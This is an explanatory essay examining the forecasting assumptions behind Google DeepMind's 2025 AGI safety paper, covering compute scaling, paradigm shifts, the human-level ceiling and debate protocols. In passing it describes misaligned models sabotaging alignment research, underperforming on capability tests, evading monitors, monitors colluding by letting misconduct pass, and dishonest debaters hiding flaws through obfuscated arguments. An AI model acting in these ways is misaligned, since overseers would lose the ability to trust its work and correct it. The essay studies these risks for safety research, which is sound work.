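# The assumptions about AI progress behind Google DeepMind's 2025 AGI safety approach

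## What the 2025 paper proposes and why it needs assumptions about the future

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is a plan for preventing the worst harms that very capable AI systems could do. Its thirty authors at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, include Shane Legg, the laboratory's co-founder and chief AGI scientist. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2 April 2025), the company's announcement, defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.

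The paper is a research agenda, which Shah and colleagues call "a roadmap rather than a solution". Many of its techniques were immature when it appeared, and the authors expected to revise the plan as evidence came in. Some press coverage presented the paper as a forecast, as in Nolan's (2025) *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, but the authors claim only that such systems are plausible by that date.

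Shah and colleagues address severe harm, which they define as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They leave the exact threshold to society. A fatal self-driving car crash falls below it, since human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes, and the permanent destruction of humanity lies well above it. They give nearly all their attention to two sources of severe harm, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is when a person uses an AI system to do damage that its developer did not intend. Misalignment is when the AI system itself knowingly acts against the developer's intent, for instance by giving a confident answer that passes human inspection even though the system has the information to recognise it as wrong. They set aside honest mistakes by AI systems, which they expect ordinary safety engineering to contain, and harms that arise from the interaction of many parties with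 no single one at fault. They also leave out governance, though they call it "equally if not more important" than the technical work.

To make its discussion concrete, the 2025 paper focuses on a level of capability called Exceptional AGI. An AI system at this level matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The level comes from a 2023 classification by Morris and colleagues, who ranked it fourth and called it "Virtuoso AGI". It is more an illustration than a boundary, because different harms need different capabilities and some harms could become possible earlier than others.

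### The evidence dilemma

For most risks of a new technology, Shah and colleagues favour a strategy they call "observe and mitigate". A company releases the technology in stages, watches for problems and fixes the ones it observes. Acting before there is evidence of a problem can do more harm than good. As an example of rules whose harms outweighed their benefits, they cite airline regulation in the United States, whose removal brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

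This strategy fails for severe harms, because the first incident may be the one that had to be prevented. The paper compares this to the Manhattan Project, where physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule that out by calculation. But researchers who prepare for a danger that does not exist yet know little about the form it will take, so they may spend years on a safeguard that proves unworkable or unnecessary. The paper calls this the evidence dilemma, a term from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, because developers must prepare for severe harms before they have much evidence about them.

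Shah and colleagues propose sorting risks by whether they can foresee how the capabilities behind them might arise. They address the foreseeable risks now, with research and safeguards. They defer the others until more is known, on the grounds that a safeguard is much easier to design once it is clear what it must guard against. They address AI-assisted cyberattacks now, since an AI system had already found at least one previously unknown vulnerability in real software. The deferred risks include an AI system that edits its own weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), along with several more speculative dangers.

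This sorting requires a forecast. Deferring a risk means judging what the next few generations of AI systems will be able to do, and that the danger will become apparent early enough for someone to build a defence. Choosing between safety methods also requires a forecast. Some approaches might one day offer strong theoretical guarantees, but nobody knows whether they will be ready in time, while rougher empirical methods are available sooner. Which to work on depends on how much time is left and whether AI systems will by then still resemble the ones researchers designed the methods for.

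### The five assumptions

Shah and colleagues therefore state their forecast openly, as five assumptions:

1. **Current paradigm continuation.** Developers will go on building the most capable AI systems as they do now, by scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capability, and improving the algorithms.
2. **No human ceiling.** AI capability will not stop advancing once it equals that of the most capable people.
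3. **Uncertain timelines.** Nobody can date the arrival of powerful AI with confidence, and it may plausibly come by 2030.
4. **Potential for accelerating improvement.** AI systems that automate research may speed up the development of better AI systems, in a loop that feeds itself.
5. **Approximate continuity.** General capabilities will make no large jumps relative to their inputs, which are computation, data and research effort, however fast they move in calendar time.

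The paper lists its assumptions twice. The extended abstract, a summary of about ten pages at the front, has four. Section 3, which contains the arguments, has five and puts the continuation of the current paradigm first. The summary includes that assumption only as a condition within another, where the authors see no barrier at the human level "under the current paradigm (broadly interpreted)", so someone who reads only the summary could easily miss it. Section 3 is the better guide to the reasoning, since much of the evidence for the other four assumptions concerns how far and how fast the current paradigm will advance.

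The assumptions also shape the paper's choice of safeguards. The paper aims for an "anytime" approach, a set of measures that a developer could put in place quickly at any point because they fit the way companies already build AI. Most of its proposals therefore extend existing practice in machine learning or computer security.

### The safety measures

Shah and colleagues aim to prevent misuse by keeping bad actors from accessing dangerous capabilities. They plan two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intend, through methods such as amplified oversight and robust training. The second, often called AI control, is to limit the harm a model can do if that training fails, mainly through monitoring and security.

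Only alignment allows bootstrapping, the use of an already aligned AI system to help align its more capable successor. An aligned system would make a real effort at that job, whereas a misaligned system restrained by safeguards might sabotage the research in ways that are hard to detect. Even safeguards that prevented every severe harm could not make a misaligned system do the work well.

Amplified oversight is the use of AI systems to help people judge outputs that they could not judge unaided. Developers commonly train a model on human ratings of its answers, which works only as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Dragan and colleagues illustrate the problem with Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that even expert players did not at first recognize as strong. Shah and colleagues set the standard at feedback as good as a person could give if they understood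 all of the system's reasons and had unlimited ability to reflect on them. Their main candidate is debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. A lawyer would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but if a second AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, the lawyer can check those lines quickly. Debate depends on lies being easier to refute than to get away with, which remains an open question. Experimental results have been mixed. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when the judge, a weaker model, had the same information as the debaters, debate did not do significantly better than asking the judge the question directly.

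Even with good feedback, a model may behave well throughout its training and then fail in a rare or unfamiliar case. Robust training aims to reduce this danger by widening the range of training situations, especially to include those that cause failures. Developers search for inputs on which the model behaves badly, then train it to behave well on them. Expert oversight of every such case would cost too much, so an AI "judge" supplies much of the feedback and refers difficult cases to the experts. When the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have become aligned, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways that the judge cannot detect. The authors therefore advise developers to check the finished model with different techniques from the ones they used to train it.

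Monitoring is meant to catch dangerous behaviour that training has failed to prevent. AI monitors check a model's outputs, mainly once it is in use, for signs that it is about to do something dangerous. A monitor that needs little compute screens everything and passes suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable one that needs more, with amplified oversight as the last resort. The operator can then investigate, substitute a safer action or, in an extreme case, shut the system down. Developers can use similar tools to spot users who are trying to extract dangerous help. A monitor may itself be misaligned and deliberately let bad behaviour pass, so Shah and colleagues propose testing monitors with realistic artificial examples of misconduct.

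The security measures are designed as if the AI system were an untrusted insider, such as an employee who could be working for a rival. The system gets only the permissions its task requires. It runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and its actions are recorded. These limits can be tighter than a human worker would tolerate. For example, an AI system that writes code might be able to read the internet but post only to a short list of approved sites. To prevent misuse by people, a developer can reserve dangerous capabilities for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. It must also protect the model's weights from theft, because a thief could remove many of the safeguards with a little further training.

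Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is not part of either line of defence but could strengthen both. If researchers could read a model's internal workings, they might catch one that behaves well only to pass its tests. They could also check whether the reasons a model gives for an answer are the ones that produced it. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field had not reached this point, calling it "quite nascent" and in need of more basic science.

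Developers use capability evaluations to tell when more demanding safeguards become necessary. They first work out how someone could cause severe harm with a model's help, then set a threshold of capability at which this becomes a serious possibility, and then measure the model on proxy tasks. For example, a tester can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen, because it would be unethical to test whether it helps an amateur build a biological weapon. Because developers cannot evaluate a model continuously, they add a safety buffer so that they are warned before the model reaches the threshold. Some measure the buffer in months, others in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

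A low score is reassuring only if the testers have drawn out everything the model can do. In 2024, Glazunov and Brand raised performance on one cybersecurity test up to twentyfold by letting the model use tools and reason step by step, among other changes. A misaligned model might also do badly on purpose.

A safety case combines the results into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Shah and colleagues take this definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. The simplest kind is the inability argument, that the model is not capable enough to cause severe harm even if someone, or the model itself, were trying to. The evidence for it comes directly from the capability evaluations. Once a model is too capable for this argument, the developer has to base the case on safeguards instead. For misalignment, the evidence would come from exercises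 in which testers play the part of a misaligned model and try to get something harmful past the monitors. Arguments based on training incentives or an understanding of the model's internal workings might eventually support stronger claims, but they need substantial further research. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues considered the inability argument appropriate for the models of the day, but warned that it "may stop applying soon".

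## The assumption that the current way of building AI continues

Shah and colleagues put learning and search at the core of the current paradigm, and define it so broadly that very little falls outside it. A system that learns acquires its abilities from examples or practice instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A system that searches tries many possible answers or moves and keeps the best. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the obvious example. AlphaGo also counts, because it learned from human games and looked ahead through possible moves as it played. The definition also includes the tools and software that let a language model act as an agent.

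*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives two examples of paradigms that would break this assumption. One is AI that hardly learns, like the expert systems of the 1980s, in which programmers wrote down a specialist's knowledge as rules. The other is mind uploading, or copying human brains into computers to create emulated people.

Shah and colleagues make this assumption only for the "foreseeable future". Their evidence extends to about 2030, though they expect the paradigm to last longer. They define the paradigm broadly, which makes the assumption more likely to be true but less informative, because two AI systems can both rely on learning and search and still need very different safeguards.

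### Why the safety plan needs it

Learning and search both need a score. A system that learns by trial and error repeats whatever earned a high score, and a search keeps whichever candidate scores best. If the score is wrong, the system gets better at the wrong thing. Amplified oversight is central to the plan because it is meant to keep the score accurate.

Even an accurate score covers only the behaviour that comes up in training, so Shah and colleagues add robust training. They also expect the score to take a lot of resources to produce, so in monitoring they would use full amplified oversight only for the most suspicious cases. Reliable estimates of a model's uncertainty would help with both training and monitoring. Developers could train a model on the cases where it is most uncertain, and a monitor could escalate the cases it cannot judge.

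Most of this would be irrelevant to an emulated person, because their motives would already be formed. An expert system wouldn't need to be overseen through a debate between AI systems either, because a programmer can read its rules.

### Two objections and six claims

Shah and colleagues ask what would prove them wrong and find two candidates. AI progress could hit a wall, which they define as slowing to an indefinite crawl before AI becomes capable of severe harm. Or the field could go through a paradigm shift, in which a new way of building AI replaces the current one. Against these objections they make six claims:

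1. Long-run gains in AI capability have come from large increases in computation, data and algorithmic efficiency.
2. These inputs can plausibly keep growing at their historical rates until about 2030.
3. Further growth in them will keep producing meaningful gains in capability.
4. The current paradigm has a large head start over any rival in expertise and investment.
5. As long as it keeps delivering progress, there is less reason to invest in alternatives.
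6. There is little evidence of a mature alternative with anything close to the same promise.

Claims 1 to 3 are reasons to think the current paradigm will keep working, and claims 4 to 6 are reasons to think a paradigm shift is unlikely. The second group depends partly on the first, because claim 5 holds only while the current paradigm keeps working. If it stopped working, a shift would become more likely.

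### The evidence against a wall

The best-known argument for claim 1 comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error with rewards. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that exploit computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues measured the effect of computation on language models. They found that prediction error falls along a smooth power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by about the same proportion. The pattern held across six orders of magnitude.

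Between 2010 and 2024, developers increased the computation used in the largest training runs about fourfold each year. That is faster than mobile phones spread in the 1980s (twofold a year) or human genome sequencing grew at its peak (3.3-fold). Algorithms also improved. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months.

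Halving every eight months is a gain of 2.8 times a year (2 to the power of 12/8). Multiplied by 4 times as much physical computation, that makes effective compute grow about 11 times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the same figure by another route. That report, which first appeared in June 2026, is also from Google DeepMind and shares three authors with the 2025 paper, including Shane Legg. It multiplies three annual growth factors: 1.5 for the computation a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. All three factors are uncertain, and the one for algorithms may be too low. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate it at about 6 times a year, which would put the total above 20.

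For claim 2, Shah and colleagues rely mostly on Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, examined whether physical limits would stop training runs from growing fourfold each year. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Epoch AI concluded that a run 10,000 times as large, at 2 × 10²⁹ operations, would likely be feasible by 2030.

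That figure is the existing trend carried forward. At 4 times a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes log 10,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 6.6 years, and 6.6 years after the release of GPT-4 is late 2029. The study's own contribution was to estimate the largest run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030:

| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030 (operations) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power, spread over many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
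| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million times |

Latency limits training runs because their steps must happen in order and each takes some minimum time. Past a certain point, extra chips cannot make a run finish sooner.

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, took about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need 5,000 times as much computation. More efficient chips, less precise arithmetic and longer training would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts, which is several times what an aluminium smelter uses. The ranges in the table are wide, and for power, chips and data the low end is below 2 × 10²⁹. The study therefore supports little more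 than "plausible", the word Shah and colleagues use in claim 2.

It also left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars needed. Shah and colleagues answer that wages and other pay for labour make up more than half of the world's economic output, so the reward for automating even part of it would be enormous.

### Whether the trend has held

Google DeepMind later commissioned an update from Epoch AI, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, published in September 2025. The report projected training runs of about 10²⁹ operations in 2030, half Epoch AI's earlier figure, on clusters of chips costing more than $100 billion. Epoch AI judged that public human-written text would last until at least 2027 and that power was unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028, and it found no compelling argument for a slowdown.

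Construction and spending have kept up so far. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because the chips also improved, OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to a November estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

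Individual sites have grown just as quickly. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the doubling time for electric power at ten months. The largest sites were approaching 1 gigawatt in late 2026. At that pace, one of them would reach 6 gigawatts, the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, around early 2029.

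It is harder to say whether the training runs themselves have stayed on trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives growth of 5 times a year since 2020, slightly faster than the rate Shah and colleagues used. But companies have become secretive, and Epoch AI acknowledged in May 2026 that it had little data on closed models after early 2025. The largest run it knows of is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 25 times as many as GPT-4. Grok 4 came out 2.3 years after GPT-4, which is how long a 25-fold increase should take at 4 times a year.

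For 2026 there are only guesses. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a speculative post on the forum LessWrong, puts the training compute of the year's largest models at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, or 65 times GPT-4's. Growth of 4 times a year would have reached that level by the spring of 2026, so the trend probably continued, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

The size of the largest training run has also become a worse guide to how much computation goes into a model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Companies had been putting much of their computation into experiments, to find better training methods before committing to a huge run. Genewein and colleagues note that later stages of training, in which a model practises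 on artificial tasks and learns from rewards, have also begun to use at least as much computation as the initial training on text.

Claim 3, that more input would keep producing more capability, has held up well. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year. Better methods clearly account for some of the difference, so this is not evidence that increasing size alone produces such gains. But the paradigm as defined includes better algorithms, and reasoning at length is one way to use more computation for search.

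### Signs of strain

The supply of new chips is growing more slowly than the leading companies' use of them. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from 6 times in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, though Epoch AI does not consider the hints of this statistically significant. The leading companies have outpaced the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which cannot go on for long. If two companies hold 20 percent of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, they will hold about 80 percent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production.

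Total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. To keep computing power quadrupling every year, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Training time is another source of growth that may soon run out. The largest runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for about a third of the increase in scale since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach that limit around 2027 if current trends continue. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, but chips are in short supply.

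Slower growth in training compute late in the decade therefore seems quite likely, but growth would not stop. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would keep adding chips every year. If training compute grew 4 times a year until the spring of 2026 and 3 times a year after that, a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would come in late 2030 instead of late 2029. If growth fell to 2 times a year, it would come in 2033.

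A shortage of data could do more damage. According to the LessWrong forecast, the largest models of 2028 will need 4.5 times more data than will be available. Repeatedly training a model on its own unfiltered output can make it worse. Genewein and colleagues still expect a lack of data to slow progress rather than stop it, because developers can use extra computation to get better answers from a model than it would usually give, then train the next model on those answers. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached superhuman play in chess and Go this way, starting with only the rules. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in games, mathematics and programming. It is less certain how far it extends to subjects without a clear test.

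### What a wall would mean for the plan

Shah and colleagues write that much of their research would lose its relevance if the current way of building AI stopped producing progress. But they say the plan would "fail relatively gracefully", because AI would not become dangerous enough to need it.

That reassurance applies only to a wall that arrives early, as their definition requires, and by late 2026 it may be too late for an early wall. Genewein and colleagues list what AI systems had already done by then. One example is finding and confirming nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and drafting the repairs. The flaws let someone with ordinary access to a machine take control of it. If progress stopped now, those abilities would remain and become cheap. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload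 falls fourfold each year, so a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. Amplified oversight of superhuman systems would become less urgent after a wall, but companies would still need to keep dangerous help away from the growing number of people who could afford it.

### Whether another method could take over

Shah and colleagues' first argument against a paradigm shift is that the industry has invested heavily in the current way of building AI. The cost of training the leading models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2024. Nvidia, whose chips are designed for this kind of AI, grew about thirtyfold in five years. Universities and companies have trained a large workforce in the relevant skills, and the online education company Coursera alone counted 6.8 million enrolments in AI courses in 2023. Companies would find it hard to use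 these chips and people as well with a rival method, and one that switched might have to write off much of what it had built.

The authors mention one opposing consideration, that a cheaper approach would be worth more as the current one becomes more expensive, but they do not think it outweighs the rest. For claim 6, they say only that they know of no serious competitor, and they admit that the argument is not decisive because science has gone through many paradigm shifts.

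Genewein and colleagues are less confident. Their definition of the current paradigm is narrower and closer to what companies do. Under it, developers train a large transformer, the standard design for language models, to predict human-produced data. They then refine the model in several stages and freeze its weights before release. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that this will not be enough for human-level AGI. Researchers are working on the missing pieces, such as much longer memory, learning during use and more reliable decisions by agents. Genewein and colleagues call these additions evolutions of the paradigm and consider some necessary.

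Google DeepMind uses "paradigm shift" to mean a more drastic change, such as a completely new architecture or way of training. Its examples include chips that imitate the firing of neurons, explicit internal models of the world, and systems that learn by trial and error from the start instead of first absorbing human text. It regards such shifts as nearly impossible to predict, but expects any such shift to come after researchers have pushed current methods as far as they will go. A stall in progress may therefore be less harmless than it looks, because researchers could use that time to develop methods that the safety plan was not designed for.

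The two Google DeepMind papers differ on what counts as a paradigm shift. Genewein and colleagues would count a system that learned by trial and error from the start as one. Shah and colleagues would place it within the current paradigm, since they cite the later versions of AlphaGo, which learned entirely by playing against themselves, as examples of that paradigm. The 2025 assumption could therefore remain true even after a change that Genewein and colleagues would call a paradigm shift.

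### The case for a shift

Google DeepMind's paper cites Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* among its evidence for the current paradigm, but Sutton is a critic of language models. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay from earlier that year, Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argue that AI is nearing the limit of what it can learn from human data. They want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. Their example of what this can achieve is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million of its own, with software checking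 each one.

All of this is learning and search, so the assumption still holds. The safety plan would be harder to carry out, though. Shah and colleagues want a training score that reflects what a well-informed person would think of the system's action. If the score is a measured result instead, a system might find ways to improve it that no informed person would approve of, so overseers would have to judge the actions as well as the results. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such agents would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that AI may become harder to interpret as it moves away from human ways of thinking.

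Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might behave, expects a sharper break. He thinks superintelligence will come from a learning algorithm closer to the human brain's, which nobody has yet worked out, rather than from language models. Once someone does work it out, the new kind of AI could go from unimpressive to superhuman with little further research and on modest hardware. If so, the head start in claim 4 would matter little, because the new AI would not need the data centres. Byrnes also rejects the idea that two systems pose similar problems just because both use machine learning. Language models behave acceptably in large part because they imitate people. MuZero, a DeepMind program, mastered chess and Go without imitating people or being told the rules, and a far more capable system of that type might have no human motives.

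The usual reply is that a new method would first produce systems weaker than full AGI, which researchers could study. Developers would probably combine the method with language models instead of starting again, as they have already done with reinforcement learning. The field has also changed direction before. Around 2020, attention moved from game-playing agents like MuZero to language models, with no obvious break in the overall trend of benchmark scores.

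I would not give that last point much weight, because it is a single case and game-playing agents were never much use for the tasks that language models took over. More importantly, the reply is mainly about timing. If a new method arrives gradually, researchers get some warning, but they still have to find out which of their safeguards work on it.

### What a shift would leave standing

Shah and colleagues accept that a paradigm shift would make many of their plans inappropriate and require them to "fundamentally reconsider" the approach. They do not say which parts would still work. The design of the measures suggests that the security measures would be least affected, because permissions, sandboxes and activity logs work the same way however an AI system acquired its abilities. Tests for dangerous capabilities should also remain usable, since they measure what a system can do.

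Amplified oversight and robust training depend more on this assumption. They could be adapted to another system that learns from a score, but would be of little use with one that does not. Interpretability tools designed for transformers might need rebuilding for a different architecture. A shift to a new kind of AI would therefore weaken the first line of defence most. Monitoring and security might still contain the new system, but developers could not rely on that system for bootstrapping.

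## The assumption that capability does not stop at the human level

Shah and colleagues assume only that the best person's ability at a task is not an upper limit for AI, so a developer has to prepare for systems that are more capable than their overseers. They do not predict that AI will surpass people at everything, or estimate how far it will surpass them.

Google DeepMind's researchers give three reasons for assuming that AI capability will not stop at the human level. AI systems have already outperformed the best people at several individual tasks. The field is moving from specialised systems towards general ones, so superhuman ability should spread to more tasks. The researchers also know of no principled argument that progress will stop once AI equals the most capable humans.

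### Superhuman results and the trend towards generality

Chess is the clearest example. In 1997, IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by a single point over six games. Chess programs then went on improving. By 2024 the strongest had an Elo rating of 3643, while the highest rating any person had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. The Elo system converts a difference in ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half:

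expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

The program's rating is 761 points higher than Carlsen's. Dividing by 400 gives about 1.90, and 10 to the power of −1.90 is about 0.0125, so the program should score 1 ÷ 1.0125, or about 98.8 percent, of the points against him. The program would clearly win, but the percentage is only approximate because the program earned its rating against other programs and Carlsen earned his against people.

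Shah and colleagues also cite Go, shogi, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the prediction of protein structures, where DeepMind's AlphaFold is more accurate than the best scientists. All of these systems were specialists, and Deep Blue could only play chess. Shah and colleagues therefore need the second support to extend their argument from a few superhuman tasks to many. In 2020, GPT-3 could translate, do arithmetic and answer questions at a basic level. By late 2024, OpenAI's o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming problems and among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the mathematical olympiad. It also beat people with PhDs on a test of graduate-level science. General systems were still well below experts at most tasks when the paper appeared, so the argument extrapolates from a trend.

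### Mathematics in 2026

That trend has since passed the human level in at least one demanding field. Genewein and colleagues list several mathematical results that AI systems had produced by late 2026. One proves that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can grow without limit in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another proves the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed-ups that quantum computers can offer, in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.

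The list also includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated with AI in a single batch, many of which Lean can check. Systems from OpenAI and Anthropic have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the time needed to solve certain logic problems grows exponentially with their size.

An open problem is a stricter test than an exam, because a model cannot have seen the answer in its training data. These results are strong evidence against a human-level limit in mathematics, where one had seemed likely because the work depends on long chains of reasoning and new ideas.

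They are much weaker evidence that AI has reached Exceptional AGI, which has to cover a wide range of tasks. Software can check a formal proof, so developers get a reliable score for training and can easily discard failed attempts. Few other kinds of work are this easy to check. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that AI lags behind in fields where success is harder to verify, such as creative writing and the design of scientific experiments.

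### An argument from a failed search

Shah and colleagues call their evidence for the third support "somewhat anecdotal". They looked for a principled argument that AI would stop at the human level and did not find one. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely they were to find such an argument if it existed. People have debated the limits of thinking machines since at least Alan Turing's 1950 paper, so a simple and decisive argument would probably be well known by now. But no search would find a limit that nobody has thought of. The third support is a good reason to put the burden of proof on those who expect a ceiling, but it is not enough to justify the assumption without the other two.

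Imitation is the strongest reason to expect a general ceiling at the human level, since a model trained to predict what people write would not obviously write better than the best of them. But this applies to only one way of training. AlphaZero learned chess and Go without human games, and language models now also learn from rewards. A ceiling is more plausible in subjects where only human judgement can be used to score answers. If the judges cannot tell a good answer from a better one, training cannot reliably produce the better one, and may instead produce whatever impresses them.

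Even if AI skill stopped at the human level, people would still need help with oversight. Shah and colleagues point out that automating human abilities, then running them faster and at a much larger scale, could lead to results beyond what people achieve. A thousand copies of an expert working without rest would also produce more work than human experts could check.

### From ratings to debate

The best evidence that AI can surpass people comes from the fields where it is easiest to supervise, such as chess and automated theorem proving. Systems in these fields do not need amplified oversight, because the rules of chess determine who won and a proof checker can verify a proof. Legal contracts and research plans have no such check, so somebody has to judge them.

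Developers have dealt with this by asking less and less of the person. At first people wrote examples of good answers for the model to copy. Rating a model's answers is easier than writing them, so developers moved on to training with human ratings. When the answers became hard to rate, researchers trained models to write critiques that point out mistakes. In a 2024 experiment by McAleese and colleagues, people who used such critiques caught more bugs in AI-written code than people working alone. But a critique may be wrong, or too hard to assess. Debate addresses this by having another copy of the model answer the critique, with the exchange continuing until the dispute comes down to something a person can check.

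Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with software. Suppose that one copy of a model has written a long and complicated change to a company's program, with a flaw that a human judge would not notice:

1. A second copy reviews the change and claims that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input.
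2. The first copy defends its work by tracing what the function does with that input, step by step.
3. The reviewer picks a single step, where the function relies on a library of ready-made code, and says that the library doesn't behave as the first copy claims.
4. The first copy cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.
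6. The judge looks up the version number and declares the reviewer the winner.

The verdict rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Over many debates, the first copy should learn that it loses points for hidden flaws, and the reviewer should learn that it loses points for false accusations. The judge never has to understand the whole program. If every claim in an argument rests on ten smaller ones, down through five levels, there are 100,000 claims at the bottom, but the debate follows one path down and the judge checks only the claim at the end.

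### What the theorems assume

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides of a debate play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. A computer could answer these questions with a moderate amount of memory, though it might take an astronomically long time. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, but real models have limits that a dishonest debater can exploit.

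It can do so with an obfuscated argument, a problem seen in experiments Barnes reported in 2020. The dishonest debater splits a false claim into, say, 100 smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The honest opponent knows that the argument contains a false claim but has only a 1 percent chance of identifying it. A later version of debate avoids this problem, but the debater has to write out its entire argument in a form a person could check. For the software example, that would mean documenting every piece of the code in detail.

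Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different remedy. One copy, the prover, still breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, now gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then choose a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither copy can locate an error, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing by hiding a flaw that neither can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a similar amount of computation.

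Some correct arguments also lose. If an argument needs all 100 of its claims to be true, and the estimator lowers each one from certain to 99 percent with independent errors, the probability of the conclusion falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not change the probability of the conclusion much. The protocol errs on the side of safety, since it rejects a true claim that has no stable argument but does not accept a false one. Stability was difficult to define correctly, and this led to an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. Three of the authors found the error and fixed it for the corrected version of July 2026.

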